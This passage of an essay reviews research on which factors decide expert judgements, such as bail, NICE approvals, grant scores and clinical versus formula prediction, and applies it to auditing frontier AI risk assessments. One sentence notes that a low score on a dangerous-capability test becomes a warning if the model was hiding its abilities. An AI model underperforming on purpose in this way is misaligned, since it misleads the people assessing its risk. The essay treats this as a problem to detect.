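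She then fitted three rules to each magistrate's decisions. Franklin's rule adds up weighted factors and predicts a punitive decision if the total reaches a threshold. Dawes' rule does the same with equal weights. The Matching Heuristic, which Dhami devised, is non-compensatory. It first checks the factor whose critical value, such as a serious offence, has most reliably gone with punitive decisions. If the case has that value, the rule predicts a punitive decision. If not, it checks the next factor, up to a maximum number fitted for that magistrate. If none of the factors checked has its critical value, the rule predicts unconditional bail.

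| Rule | Correct on the 27 cases used for fitting | Correct on the seven new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Heuristic | 74.0% | 65.6% |
| Franklin's rule | 73.6% | 59.3% |
| Dawes' rule | 69.4% | 63.0% |

For three-quarters of the magistrates, the best version of the Matching Heuristic checked only one factor. The factors in the 27 cases were uncorrelated, so redundancy among them can't explain this. But the magistrates didn't all use the same factor. Each of the nine factors appeared in some of the magistrates' rules, from 6% for race, age and the strength of the prosecution's case to 23% for previous convictions and bail record.

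The magistrates' own rankings of the factors barely correlated with the fitted rankings (average correlation 0.09). Of the 61 magistrates whose fitted rule used a single factor, 13 named that factor as the most important, compared with about seven expected from random guessing. The magistrates tended to rank gender and the requests of police and prosecutors lower than their decisions implied, and the factors named in the law higher.

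Dhami also had observers record what happened at real hearings in two courts. The Matching Heuristic again predicted decisions better than the two rules that added up the factors. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, her 2003 article on this study, describes the magistrates as passing the buck, because they relied on what the police, the prosecution or a previous court had already decided. The decisive factor is then somebody else's overall judgement, which may reflect many other factors, though Dhami found that these earlier decisions were not related to the characteristics of the case.

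In a third study, some magistrates received extra information of the kind that bail information schemes provide. It didn't affect their decisions, but it made them more confident. A longer list of evidence in a risk report could likewise make its writers more confident without changing their conclusions.

### What the bail results can't establish

The Matching Heuristic's lead over the other rules is small. Out of seven new cases per magistrate, it got on average less than half a case more right than Franklin's rule. That difference was statistically significant when the two rules were compared directly, but there was no significant difference when all three rules were tested together. For 57 of the 81 magistrates, the rule that best fitted the 27 cases was not the one that best predicted the new ones.

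All three rules may have been of little use on those seven cases. Dhami reports accuracy separately for punitive and non-punitive decisions, and the averages suggest that perhaps three-quarters of the decisions on the new cases were punitive. If so, always predicting "punitive" would probably have beaten all three rules. The magistrates' inconsistency was part of the problem. Only 29 of them made the same decision on all seven repeated cases, and no rule can fully predict decisions that change when the same case is repeated.

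The Matching Heuristic also had an advantage in how it was fitted. Dhami tried every possible number of factors for each magistrate and kept the number that worked best, but set the thresholds of the other two rules with a simple average. When several numbers did equally well, she kept the smallest, which makes one-factor rules more common.

Its way of choosing critical values can also pick the wrong one. It picks the value with the largest number of punitive decisions, rather than the highest rate, and 18 of the 27 defendants were men. If a magistrate were punitive towards 10 of the 18 men and 8 of the 9 women, the rule would treat being a man as the reason for a punitive decision, even though this magistrate was much harsher on women.

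Bröder (2002), in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, tested Dhami and Ayton's whole procedure on simulated data, where the researcher knows which rule produced the decisions and can check whether the analysis recovers it. Bröder showed that the conclusions drawn from the procedure were not valid. Magistrates may still decide without weighing every factor, but the procedure couldn't establish that they do.

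Hoffman had warned in 1960 that a good fit doesn't reveal a mental process. If a person's judgements equal *X* + *Y*, and neither number is negative, they also equal

$$\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$$

Both formulas predict every judgement perfectly, but a person would take different steps to work out each one. Hoffman's word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula is correct but doesn't show how the atoms are arranged.

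Whether a magistrate's decisions come down to a few factors depends only on how well those factors predict them. A good fit doesn't show how the magistrate decides, though, because either a shortcut or a careful weighing of all nine factors could produce it.

One result does suggest that some magistrates may use shortcuts. The Matching Heuristic correctly predicted the decisions of magistrates in metropolitan courts in 71% of new cases, compared with 56% for those in provincial courts, while the other rules did about equally well for both groups. Dhami suggests that heavier caseloads in the cities may encourage quick decisions, but the study didn't measure workload.

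### Decisions about medicines and grants

Researchers can study real decisions on a much larger scale when institutions keep numerical records. NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should pay for, considers a treatment's cost per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life adjusted for the patient's health. It also considers other factors, such as disease severity, but doesn't publish weights for them.

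*The Influence of Cost-Effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions* (Dakin et al., 2015) analysed the decisions NICE had published by the end of 2011. Cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicted 82% of them, and few other factors were statistically significant. Since NICE approves more treatments than it rejects, always guessing "yes" would also be right more than half the time, so cost-effectiveness improves on guessing by less than the 82% suggests.

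In Dakin and colleagues' model, a treatment costing about £40,000 per quality-adjusted life year had a 50% chance of rejection, though NICE's stated range was £20,000 to £30,000. They thought the gap might be explained by other factors that influenced only a few decisions or were hard to measure. If those factors mostly favour approval, a committee that starts from £30,000 would, judging by its decisions, look like one that uses £40,000 and considers nothing else.

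The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, asks reviewers to score each grant application from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. A panel then discusses the stronger applications, and its members give each an overall score. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues studied 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013 in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (2016).

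The score for approach, meaning the research plan and methods, was the main predictor of both the overall score and funding, followed by the significance score. An earlier study had concluded that all five criteria contributed, but hadn't estimated how much each one contributed.

Differences in how widely the scores spread may explain part of this. Approach scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points and environment scores 0.9. If the criteria were uncorrelated and had equal nominal weights, approach would account for about 31% of the variation in the total and environment for 13%. Most applicants work at good institutions, so the environment score doesn't separate them much. Environment could still be decisive for an applicant without a usable laboratory.

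Career awards at the NIH's cancer institute show a similar pattern. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* reports that the research plan had the strongest correlation with the overall score (0.78) and environment the weakest (0.49). Variation in scores doesn't fully explain this pattern, because scores for the career development plan varied about as much as those for the research plan but had less influence. The criteria also overlapped. For instance, mentor and environment scores had a correlation of 0.63, perhaps because good mentors tend to work at good institutions.

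### Scores from before the decision

| Decision | Factors listed | Factors with most influence | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence ratings (Hoffman's two participants) | 9 | Differed between the two | Correlations of 0.95 and 0.83 |
| Teenagers' maturity, Ohio | 6 | 2 to 4 per judge | 25–56% of variation |
| Policy-capturing studies in general | 3 to 38 | About 3 per person | Above 80% of variation for some people, much less for others |
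| Bail, invented cases | 9 | 1 for most magistrates, but not the same one | 74% on fitted cases, 66% on new ones |
| Bail, real hearings | Whatever observers recorded in court | Earlier decisions by police, prosecutors or courts | Better than the two rules that add up factors |
| NICE | Several, without weights | Cost-effectiveness | 82% |
| NIH research grants | 5 | Approach, then significance | Given as the effect of each criterion, not a success rate |
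| Cancer institute awards | 5 | Research plan | Correlation of 0.78 for the research plan alone |

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the percentage of correct predictions depends on how often each outcome occurs. For example, always predicting rejection would have been right for 83% of the NIH applications.

The studies also differ in when each factor got its value. With invented cases, the researcher set the values before anyone made a decision, so a magistrate couldn't rewrite a serious offence as a minor one to fit the result. Stampeding therefore can't produce the pattern in these studies, though it can in court opinions. At real hearings, observers recorded the facts themselves instead of relying on the magistrates' explanations, so their data had similar protection.

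The NICE record is harder to interpret. Companies and independent academics estimate a treatment's cost-effectiveness before the committee meets, but the committee decides which estimate is most plausible while it is considering the treatment. A committee that wanted to approve a drug might therefore find the more favourable estimate more convincing.

At the NIH, reviewers score the criteria before the panel's final score exists, and even applications the panel never discusses have criterion scores. But the same reviewers also give a preliminary overall score, so they may form a general opinion of an application and then choose five criterion scores to match it. A separate study, *NIH peer review*, found that the criterion scores completely accounted for the difference in preliminary overall scores between Black and white applicants. That could mean that race had no effect beyond the merits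 of the application, or that it had already affected the criterion scores, and the timing of the scores doesn't show which.

Invented cases avoid the problem only by leaving out a large part of the work. Dhami's magistrates read that the prosecution's case was strong or weak, but in court somebody has to work that out from the evidence. An AI developer's staff likewise spend much of their time deciding what a test result means. A study that gave them finished findings to combine would miss any factor that affects how they interpret the tests.

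## Whether deciding on a few factors makes judgment worse

An expert who relies on three factors out of nine may be ignoring useful evidence, or may have found the three that matter. Policy capturing can't show which, because it doesn't compare the expert's judgments with outcomes. Other studies do, and most find that simple rules predict outcomes at least as well as experts.

This research goes back to *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which the American psychologist Paul Meehl published in 1954. Meehl compared clinical judgment, in which a specialist combines the evidence in their head, with actuarial judgment, in which a formula based on past cases combines it. He concluded that the formula would never predict less accurately than the specialist when both used the same information and there were only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole.

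The formulas could be very crude. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one that the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried on 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess gave each man one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

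Two prison psychiatrists also assessed the men. When they predicted that a man would keep to his parole, one was right 85% of the time and the other 80%. When they predicted that he would break it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, respectively. With a cutoff of ten points, Burgess's formula was right 86% of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to his parole and 51% when it predicted that he would break it. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

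### The record since Meehl

The best-known review, which William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, covered 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Recht's summary, formulas were more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, the two were about level in 48%, and experts were substantially better in less than 6%.

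*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, looked at 56 years of predictions by mental health practitioners and also found formulas somewhat more accurate than the practitioners. In a set of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the practitioner.

Recent medical evidence is less favourable to formulas. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models at predicting patients' outcomes. They measured AUC, the chance of ranking a patient who later has the outcome above one who doesn't. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 comparisons, 25% favoured the models, 28% favoured the doctors, and most of the rest showed no significant difference. The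 models gave more realistic probabilities, but only four studies compared this. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies as at high risk of bias, so the review weakens the older finding but doesn't overturn it.

The formula's advantage is partly built into the contest, as Recht points out. Take a group of prisoners with identical records, 70% of whom will reoffend. A formula that predicts reoffending for all of them is right 70% of the time. An expert who sees only the same records can't tell the prisoners apart. If the expert follows hunches and predicts reoffending for 70% of them, the expected accuracy is

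$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=58\%$$

No other way of varying the predictions within the group would beat 70% on average. This argument assumes that the expert knows nothing beyond the record, that future prisoners will resemble past ones, and that average accuracy is the right measure.

### A formula that copies the expert

A formula based on past cases requires known outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, looked for a way to improve experts' judgement without using outcomes. He used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based only on the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg used policy capturing to model each psychologist's ratings as a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He then compared the psychologists and their models with the hospitals'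 diagnoses, which he had not used to build the models.

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. The typical improvement was small, from a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses to 0.31. When Goldberg fitted the models to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the others, 79% were still more accurate than their psychologists.

A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. Someone who is tired or distracted may rate the same patient differently on two days, and this random variation can only make the ratings less accurate. The model removes it, but also removes any skill that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg worked out the net effect on the correlation as

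$$GR_e(1-R_s)-C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here *R<sub>e</sub>* is how well a weighted sum can predict the truth, *R<sub>s</sub>* is how well another weighted sum can predict the psychologist's ratings, and *G* is how closely the two sums agree. *C* measures whether the part of the ratings that the model misses is related to the truth. With the average values in the study, removing the inconsistency raised accuracy by about 0.07, and losing the extra skill lowered it by about 0.05. The psychologists therefore had some skill that their models lacked, but their inconsistency slightly outweighed it.

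Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than the typical model, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a model to that average didn't improve the correlation, because averaging had already removed most of the random variation.

### Rough weights are often good enough

Dhami named the equal-weight rule in her bail study after Robyn Dawes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) tested how much the weights matter by comparing several ways of choosing them. One was to pick the weights at random but keep the direction of each factor, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

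| What people had to predict | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

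Models with random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, so the judges' own weights can't have been the main reason their models succeeded. It was mostly enough to know whether each factor should raise or lower the prediction and to apply that consistently.

Fitted weights beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases and 11 factors. The grade predictions had 90 cases and 10 factors. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per factor to do better than equal weights on new cases.

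A small example shows why rough weights work. Suppose two assessors score the same set of AI models on two factors, *X* and *Y*, which have the same spread and for which higher means more dangerous. One assessor thinks *Y* matters twice as much and uses *X* + 2*Y*. The other uses 2*X* + *Y*. If the factors have a correlation of *r*, the two totals have a correlation of

$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}$$

The correlation between the assessors' totals is 0.80 when the factors are unrelated and 0.93 when *r* is 0.5, so the assessors largely agree even though they have opposite views about what matters. But if *r* is −0.8, the correlation is zero. Rough weights are safe when the factors tend to rise together, but can be very unsafe when one tends to rise as the other falls.

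Two assessors whose scores correlate at 0.80 can still disagree about individual models. If the scores follow bell curves and each assessor flags every model with an above-average total, they will disagree about roughly one model in five. Dawes defended correlation as the right measure because most social decisions involve picking the best of several options, but a capability determination is a decision about whether one model exceeds a threshold.

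Sometimes a single factor is enough to make an accurate judgment. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 companies and tried to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the companies correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities would have classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better than that. But Dawes chose that ratio with the results already available, and somebody choosing in advance might have picked a worse one.

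Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In another study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

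### Stopping at the first useful factor

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, two psychologists, went further and dropped the adding up. Their take-the-best rule chooses between two options by looking at one factor at a time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it on the question of which of two German cities has more people:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
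2. If you have heard of both, consider the most reliable clue first, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league.
3. If you know that one city has the clue and don't know that the other does, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise go to the next clue, and guess if you run out.

They simulated people who knew different amounts about the cities. Take-the-best gave the right answer 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.7% for regression, which used every clue with fitted weights. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information out of a possible 20. A version that went through the clues in random order got 64.7%, so knowing the best order improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

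A rule that ignores most of the evidence can do this well partly because many comparisons are easy. *“Take-the-Best” and other simple strategies* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2003) examines every possible pair of options described by three yes-or-no factors. There are eight possible descriptions, which make 28 pairs. In 19 of the pairs, one option is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one, so any sensible rule chooses it.

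In the other nine pairs, which option is better depends on the true weights. Take-the-best gets all nine right if each factor outweighs all the less important ones combined, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, an option with only the first factor is worth 0.40 and one with only the other two is worth 0.60, but take-the-best chooses the first option because it decides on the first factor alone. This is its only mistake among the 28 pairs. Counting the factors equally and using take-the-best only to break ties gets all 28 right with these weights.

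Real data are also noisy. Hogarth and Karelaia found that with noisy data, take-the-best does little better than a rule that chooses the obviously better option when there is one and otherwise tosses a coin. In a separate analysis, they found that whether one variable can beat several depends partly on how much the variables differ in predictive value and how closely they are correlated. If the factors are highly correlated, stopping early loses little accuracy.

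In a safety assessment, the worry is that take-the-best could rate a model as safe because it looks safe on the most important factor, even when several smaller concerns together outweigh that factor.

### Broken legs and extreme values

Meehl himself made the best-known argument for leaving experts some discretion. Suppose a formula correctly gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare.

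Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things but thought somebody should count how often their exceptions turn out to be right. Suppose the formula is right on 900 of 1,000 Fridays, and an expert overrides it on all ten Fridays when the professor really has a broken leg, which raises the total to 910. The expert also overrides it on 40 other Fridays because the professor looked tired. If the formula would have been right on 36 of those and wrong on four, the total falls to 878, which is worse than using the formula alone.

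This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a danger is 100 times worse than a false alarm, overriding a formula that indicates safety is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%, while overriding one that indicates danger requires near certainty that there is none. A developer could therefore reasonably give its staff much more freedom to override a formula for the sake of caution than to allow a release.

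Some factors matter only at extreme values, and averaging can hide them. If a developer averages five danger scores from 0 to 10, a model that scores 10 on one and 0 on the others gets the same average as a model that scores 2 on everything. The first model may be far more dangerous. A formula fitted to past models wouldn't correct this if none of them had scored above 3 on that factor. The usual remedy is to add a trigger for any very high score.

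Rare outcomes are hard to predict even with a good formula. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites an earlier review of 17 models that were accurate overall but whose accuracy at predicting an actual suicide was "near zero". Suppose one person in 1,000 will have the outcome, and a test catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Fewer than 1% of the people it flags will have the outcome. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes critics' worry about missed cases. Most suicides occur among people the models rate as low risk, so a low score might falsely reassure a clinician, who then withholds treatment. But clinicians who judge without a model must also predict a rare outcome, so these problems don't show that unaided judgement would do better.

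People who assess the risk of violence, for example before a patient leaves a secure hospital, often use a compromise called structured professional judgement. The assessor rates every factor on a fixed list, then gives an overall rating of low, moderate or high based on how the factors fit together in the person's case, rather than by adding up the ratings. The HCR-20, one of the most widely used tools of this kind, has 20 factors covering the person's history, recent mental state and future circumstances. The assessor may rate the overall risk as high because of one or two factors if they are serious enough.

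Studies have generally found that these ratings predict violence about as well as actuarial scores. The added discretion therefore doesn't seem to do much harm, but it hasn't clearly improved accuracy either. The fixed list at least makes the assessor look at every factor before deciding on a few.

### What carries over to frontier AI

AI developers' risk assessments resemble structured professional judgement in form, since developers also work through a list of factors and then make an overall judgement. But researchers chose the factors for violence partly by following people over time to see who became violent. Nobody can do this for catastrophes caused by AI, and most of the other conditions behind the results on formulas don't hold for AI risk either.

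The most basic problem is that there are almost no outcomes to learn from. If a developer released 30 models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the highest value of *p* compatible with that record at the usual 95% level would come from

$$(1-p)^{30}=0.05$$

This gives a *p* of about 9.5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Developers can learn from smaller events, such as security incidents or abilities that users discover after release, but a method that predicts smaller events well might still miss a catastrophe.

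Fitting weights to ten factors would also take 150 to 200 cases with known outcomes, by Dawes's rule of thumb. AI developers have made far fewer determinations, and most have no outcome that anyone could score.

Equal weights avoid the need for all this data, but they require each factor to point the same way whatever the other factors show, which some AI evidence does not. For example, a low score on a dangerous-capability test becomes a warning if the model was hiding what it could do. Factors scored as dangers may also be negatively correlated, as "high capability" and "weak protections" could be if stronger models get stronger protections. The choice of weights then matters much more, as the two assessors' totals showed.

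Formulas also depend on the future resembling the past. A formula fitted to Anthropic's May 2025 results on automated research would have relied on tests that stopped distinguishing between models within a year.

Average accuracy is a better measure of parole decisions than of decisions about catastrophic risk. Suppose a rule judges 99 out of 100 models correctly, but its one mistake is to release a model that causes a catastrophe. An expert who restricts five harmless models but catches the dangerous one is right 95 times. The rule is more accurate on average, but almost everyone would prefer the expert.

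Finally, a parole formula can use facts that prisoners can't change, such as their age or original offence, whereas an AI developer controls how it trains its model. If one virology test decides whether a model needs expensive protections, the developer could remove the knowledge that the test covers and leave closely related knowledge in place. This needn't be dishonest, because staff naturally work on the number that decides the outcome. Averaging ten tests reduces the problem, since a change on one test moves the average by only a tenth as much. But a developer that knows the weights can still start with whichever tests are easiest to change.

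The measured accuracy of formulas therefore doesn't transfer to AI risk assessments. Grove's 10% isn't evidence that a fixed rule would judge a developer's models better than a committee, or that the committee is judging badly. The success of take-the-best is equally weak support for deciding on one or two factors, because nobody knows whether one AI risk factor outweighs all the smaller ones combined.

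The case for consistency holds up better because it doesn't depend on knowing outcomes. If a committee would reach different conclusions from the same evidence on different days, the difference can't come from the model. Goldberg proposed his method for situations where nobody knows the right answers, although he had to test it where the answers were known. Averaging several people's independent judgements should help for the same reason, and it doesn't require a long series of past decisions.

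Applying a rule consistently doesn't correct a mistake that all the judges share. Goldberg quotes two earlier psychologists, Cronbach and Gleser, who warned that if all the judges misunderstand a piece of evidence, a formula based on their judgements will misuse it too. If everyone at a developer wrongly trusted the same test, a fixed rule based on their judgements would repeat the error for every model.

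Writing down the weights also remains useful, as Dawes shows with a dispute in Denver in the 1970s. The police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker, and opponents said they would cause worse injuries. Both sides called in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question of what mattered from the question of how each bullet performed. The policymakers named three factors, which were stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, and the ballistics experts rated each bullet on those alone. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal.

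This led to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and all sides accepted it. The equal weights weren't crucial, because any set of weights would have chosen one of the same eight bullets. Every other bullet was clearly worse than some alternative. The decision benefited more from no longer requiring the bullet experts to judge how much an injury mattered.

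An AI developer could divide the work similarly, with testers reporting what they found on each factor and executives stating how much each factor counts. Critics could then see whether they disagreed with the findings or with the weights. The developer could still base its decision on one factor, but it would have to say so.

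## How to audit an AI risk assessment for decisive factors

An outside auditor can find out which factors decide a developer's risk assessments by studying its past determinations or by asking its staff to decide invented cases. Past determinations are real but scarce. The auditor can write as many invented cases as the staff have time for, but they may treat these differently from real ones.

### Coding past decisions

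The trademark scholars had to take each finding from an opinion that the judge wrote after choosing a winner. An auditor of AI determinations can do better if the developer has kept dated records, because most of the evidence about a model exists before anyone decides. The audit has six steps:

1. Choose one threshold and one period, and include every determination the developer made on that threshold. Beebe did the equivalent by taking every reported trial-court opinion that went beyond citing the test. A developer that picked the cases itself could leave out the awkward ones.
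2. List the factors in the framework that applied at the time, and define what counts as a "yes" on each before looking at any outcome.
3. Collect evidence dated before the decision, such as raw test results, original survey answers, testers' notes and early drafts.
4. Remove the outcome and the model's name, and give each factor to at least two coders who don't see the other factors.
5. Find the single factor that best predicts the outcomes, then the best pair. Compare both with always guessing the commoner outcome.
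6. Write down the best rule and test it on later determinations.

System cards are unsuitable for the third step because their writers already knew the conclusion. A developer's public account can also differ from its private one. Brinsa reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that progress had not doubled.

Missing evidence needs its own category in the coding. Many trademark lawyers consider consumer surveys the best evidence of confusion, but Beebe found that parties rarely present them. A coder who counted every missing survey as a finding of no confusion would badly misjudge how much surveys matter. AI developers also skip tests, so the coding needs to distinguish tests that nobody ran from tests that the model failed.

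The auditor should report how often the coders agreed, after allowing for luck. If 90% of the findings on a factor are reassuring, two coders who guessed at that rate without reading anything would agree 82% of the time. The usual correction is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected from guessing. Coders who agreed on 88% of these cases would score only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

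Hiding the outcome is hard because anyone who follows AI would recognise the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, even without its name. Coders from other fields would help, and the auditor can ask them afterwards which models they recognised. The auditor could also use a language model whose training data end before the decision and so can't include the outcome, though this model would be older and probably less capable.

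### What five decisions can show

Suppose a developer has made five determinations on a threshold, and the auditor codes six yes/no factors that have nothing to do with the outcomes. Each behaves like a fair coin. The chance that a given factor is "yes" for exactly the models that crossed the threshold is 1 in 32. The chance that it is "no" for exactly those models is also 1 in 32, and an auditor searching for patterns would find that just as impressive. So each factor has a 1 in 16 chance of sorting all five cases perfectly, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is

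$$1-\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^6\approx 32\%$$

About a third of such audits would therefore find a "decisive factor" where none exists.

Pairs of factors are much more likely than single factors to fit perfectly by coincidence. If three of the five models crossed the threshold, and the auditor accepts any rule that combines two factors, the chance that some pair sorts all five correctly is about 79%. Adding cases quickly reduces the chance of a coincidental fit, which for single factors falls to about 1.2% with ten determinations.

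An auditor can measure this kind of luck by shuffling the outcomes among the cases, repeating the search and counting how often it finds a rule as good as the original. But five outcomes that split three to two have only ten possible arrangements, including the real one. Even if the original rule fits perfectly, the search will find an equally good rule in at least 10% of the arrangements, so the result can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

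Testing the rule on later determinations is a stronger check, but it takes time. If three-quarters of outcomes are the same, a rule that always predicts that outcome would still have a 10% chance of getting eight in a row right. That chance falls below 5% only at eleven in a row. Combining several companies or thresholds would supply more cases, but it would also mix decisions made under different rules.

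Real factors can be more misleading than coins, because most measures of AI rise over time. Suppose a developer decides seven times that its models are below a threshold, and then three times that they have crossed it. Anything that grew throughout that period, such as the company's electricity bill, will perfectly separate the first seven decisions from the last three, even if it influenced none of them. Shuffling doesn't solve this, because the pattern isn't due to chance.

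The most useful cases are those that go against the trend and those decided at the same time, such as Anthropic's decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Developers have made so few determinations that an auditor would learn more from comparing such cases than from fitting a rule. These comparisons can also suggest which factors to test with invented cases.

### Sixteen invented files

The second audit adapts policy capturing, the method Dhami used with magistrates. The auditor writes files about imaginary models and gives them to the people who would make the real determination. Each file covers the same factors, and the auditor varies each factor independently across the files.

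Six yes/no factors can combine in 64 ways, but a standard fractional design needs only sixteen files. The auditor writes out all sixteen combinations of the first four factors. The fifth factor is "yes" when an odd number of the first three are "yes", and the sixth is "yes" when an odd number of the second, third and fourth are. For a threshold on automated research, the files might look like this:

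| File | 1. Passes research tasks | 2. Staff think it could replace them | 3. Progress has doubled | 4. AI explains recent gains | 5. Outside testers found a big jump | 6. Works well unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
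| 6 | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 9 | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 10 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 11 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 12 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 13 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 14 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 15 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 16 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

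Each factor is "yes" in eight files and "no" in eight, and no two factors are correlated. Assessors read the files in random order. For each file, they rate from 0 to 100 how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold, then give a decision.

A factor's main effect is the average rating of the eight files where it is "yes" minus the average of the other eight. If the files where staff think the model could replace them average 74 and the rest average 34, that factor's main effect is 40 points. The other factors cancel out because each is "yes" in half the files in each group.

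Main effects also give effective weights. If the six effects are *d*₁ to *d*₆, factor *i* accounts for

$$\frac{d_i^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}$$

of the variation that the six explain by simple addition. With effects of 40, 20, 10, 5, 5 and 5 points, the first factor accounts for 74%, the second for 18%, the third for 5%, and each of the others for about 1%. An assessor like this has come close to deciding on two factors.

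The auditor can detect smaller effects when assessors are more consistent. If one assessor's ratings of the same file would vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points, each main effect has a standard error of 5 points, so the three smallest effects in the example could easily be zero. Averaging five assessors who vary this much would reduce the standard error to about 2.2 points. With only yes/no decisions, the standard error for one assessor could be as large as 25 percentage points, so the auditor should ask for ratings too.

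Different decision rules can give a factor the same average effect. Suppose assessors decide that a model has crossed the threshold if *either* of two factors is "yes". A "yes" on each factor then raises the share of "crossed" decisions by 50 percentage points. The increase is the same if the assessors require *both* factors. The auditor can tell the two rules apart by counting how many of the 16 models cross the threshold, which is 12 under the "either" rule and four under the "both" rule.

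In this design, separating any joint effect of factors 1 and 2 from any joint effect of factors 3 and 5 requires extra files.

No two of the sixteen files differ on just one factor, so they don't directly test the effect of reversing a single factor. To test that, the auditor can pick the file that most resembles the developer's latest model and write six copies, each with a different factor reversed. That makes 22 files, or eleven hours of reading at half an hour each.

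The files also have to be believable. Staff may stop taking the exercise seriously if a file describes a model that could replace the whole research team but fails every research task. The auditor can describe the findings less starkly, or drop the absurd files and accept some correlation between factors.

Assessors also don't have to interpret evidence when a file contains only finished findings, as in Dhami's cases. Some files should therefore contain raw evidence, such as score tables with margins of error and interview excerpts. Every file should include the same ambiguous item, perhaps a page of interview notes, and assessors should score how worrying it is on its own. If they give the page 6 out of 10 in alarming files and 3 out of 10 in reassuring ones, their view of the rest of the file has changed how they read the page.

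### Sealing the scores on a real decision

Invented files don't show how the developer made a particular decision. If the decision is still under way, the auditor can instead ask the developer to record its findings in a certain order.

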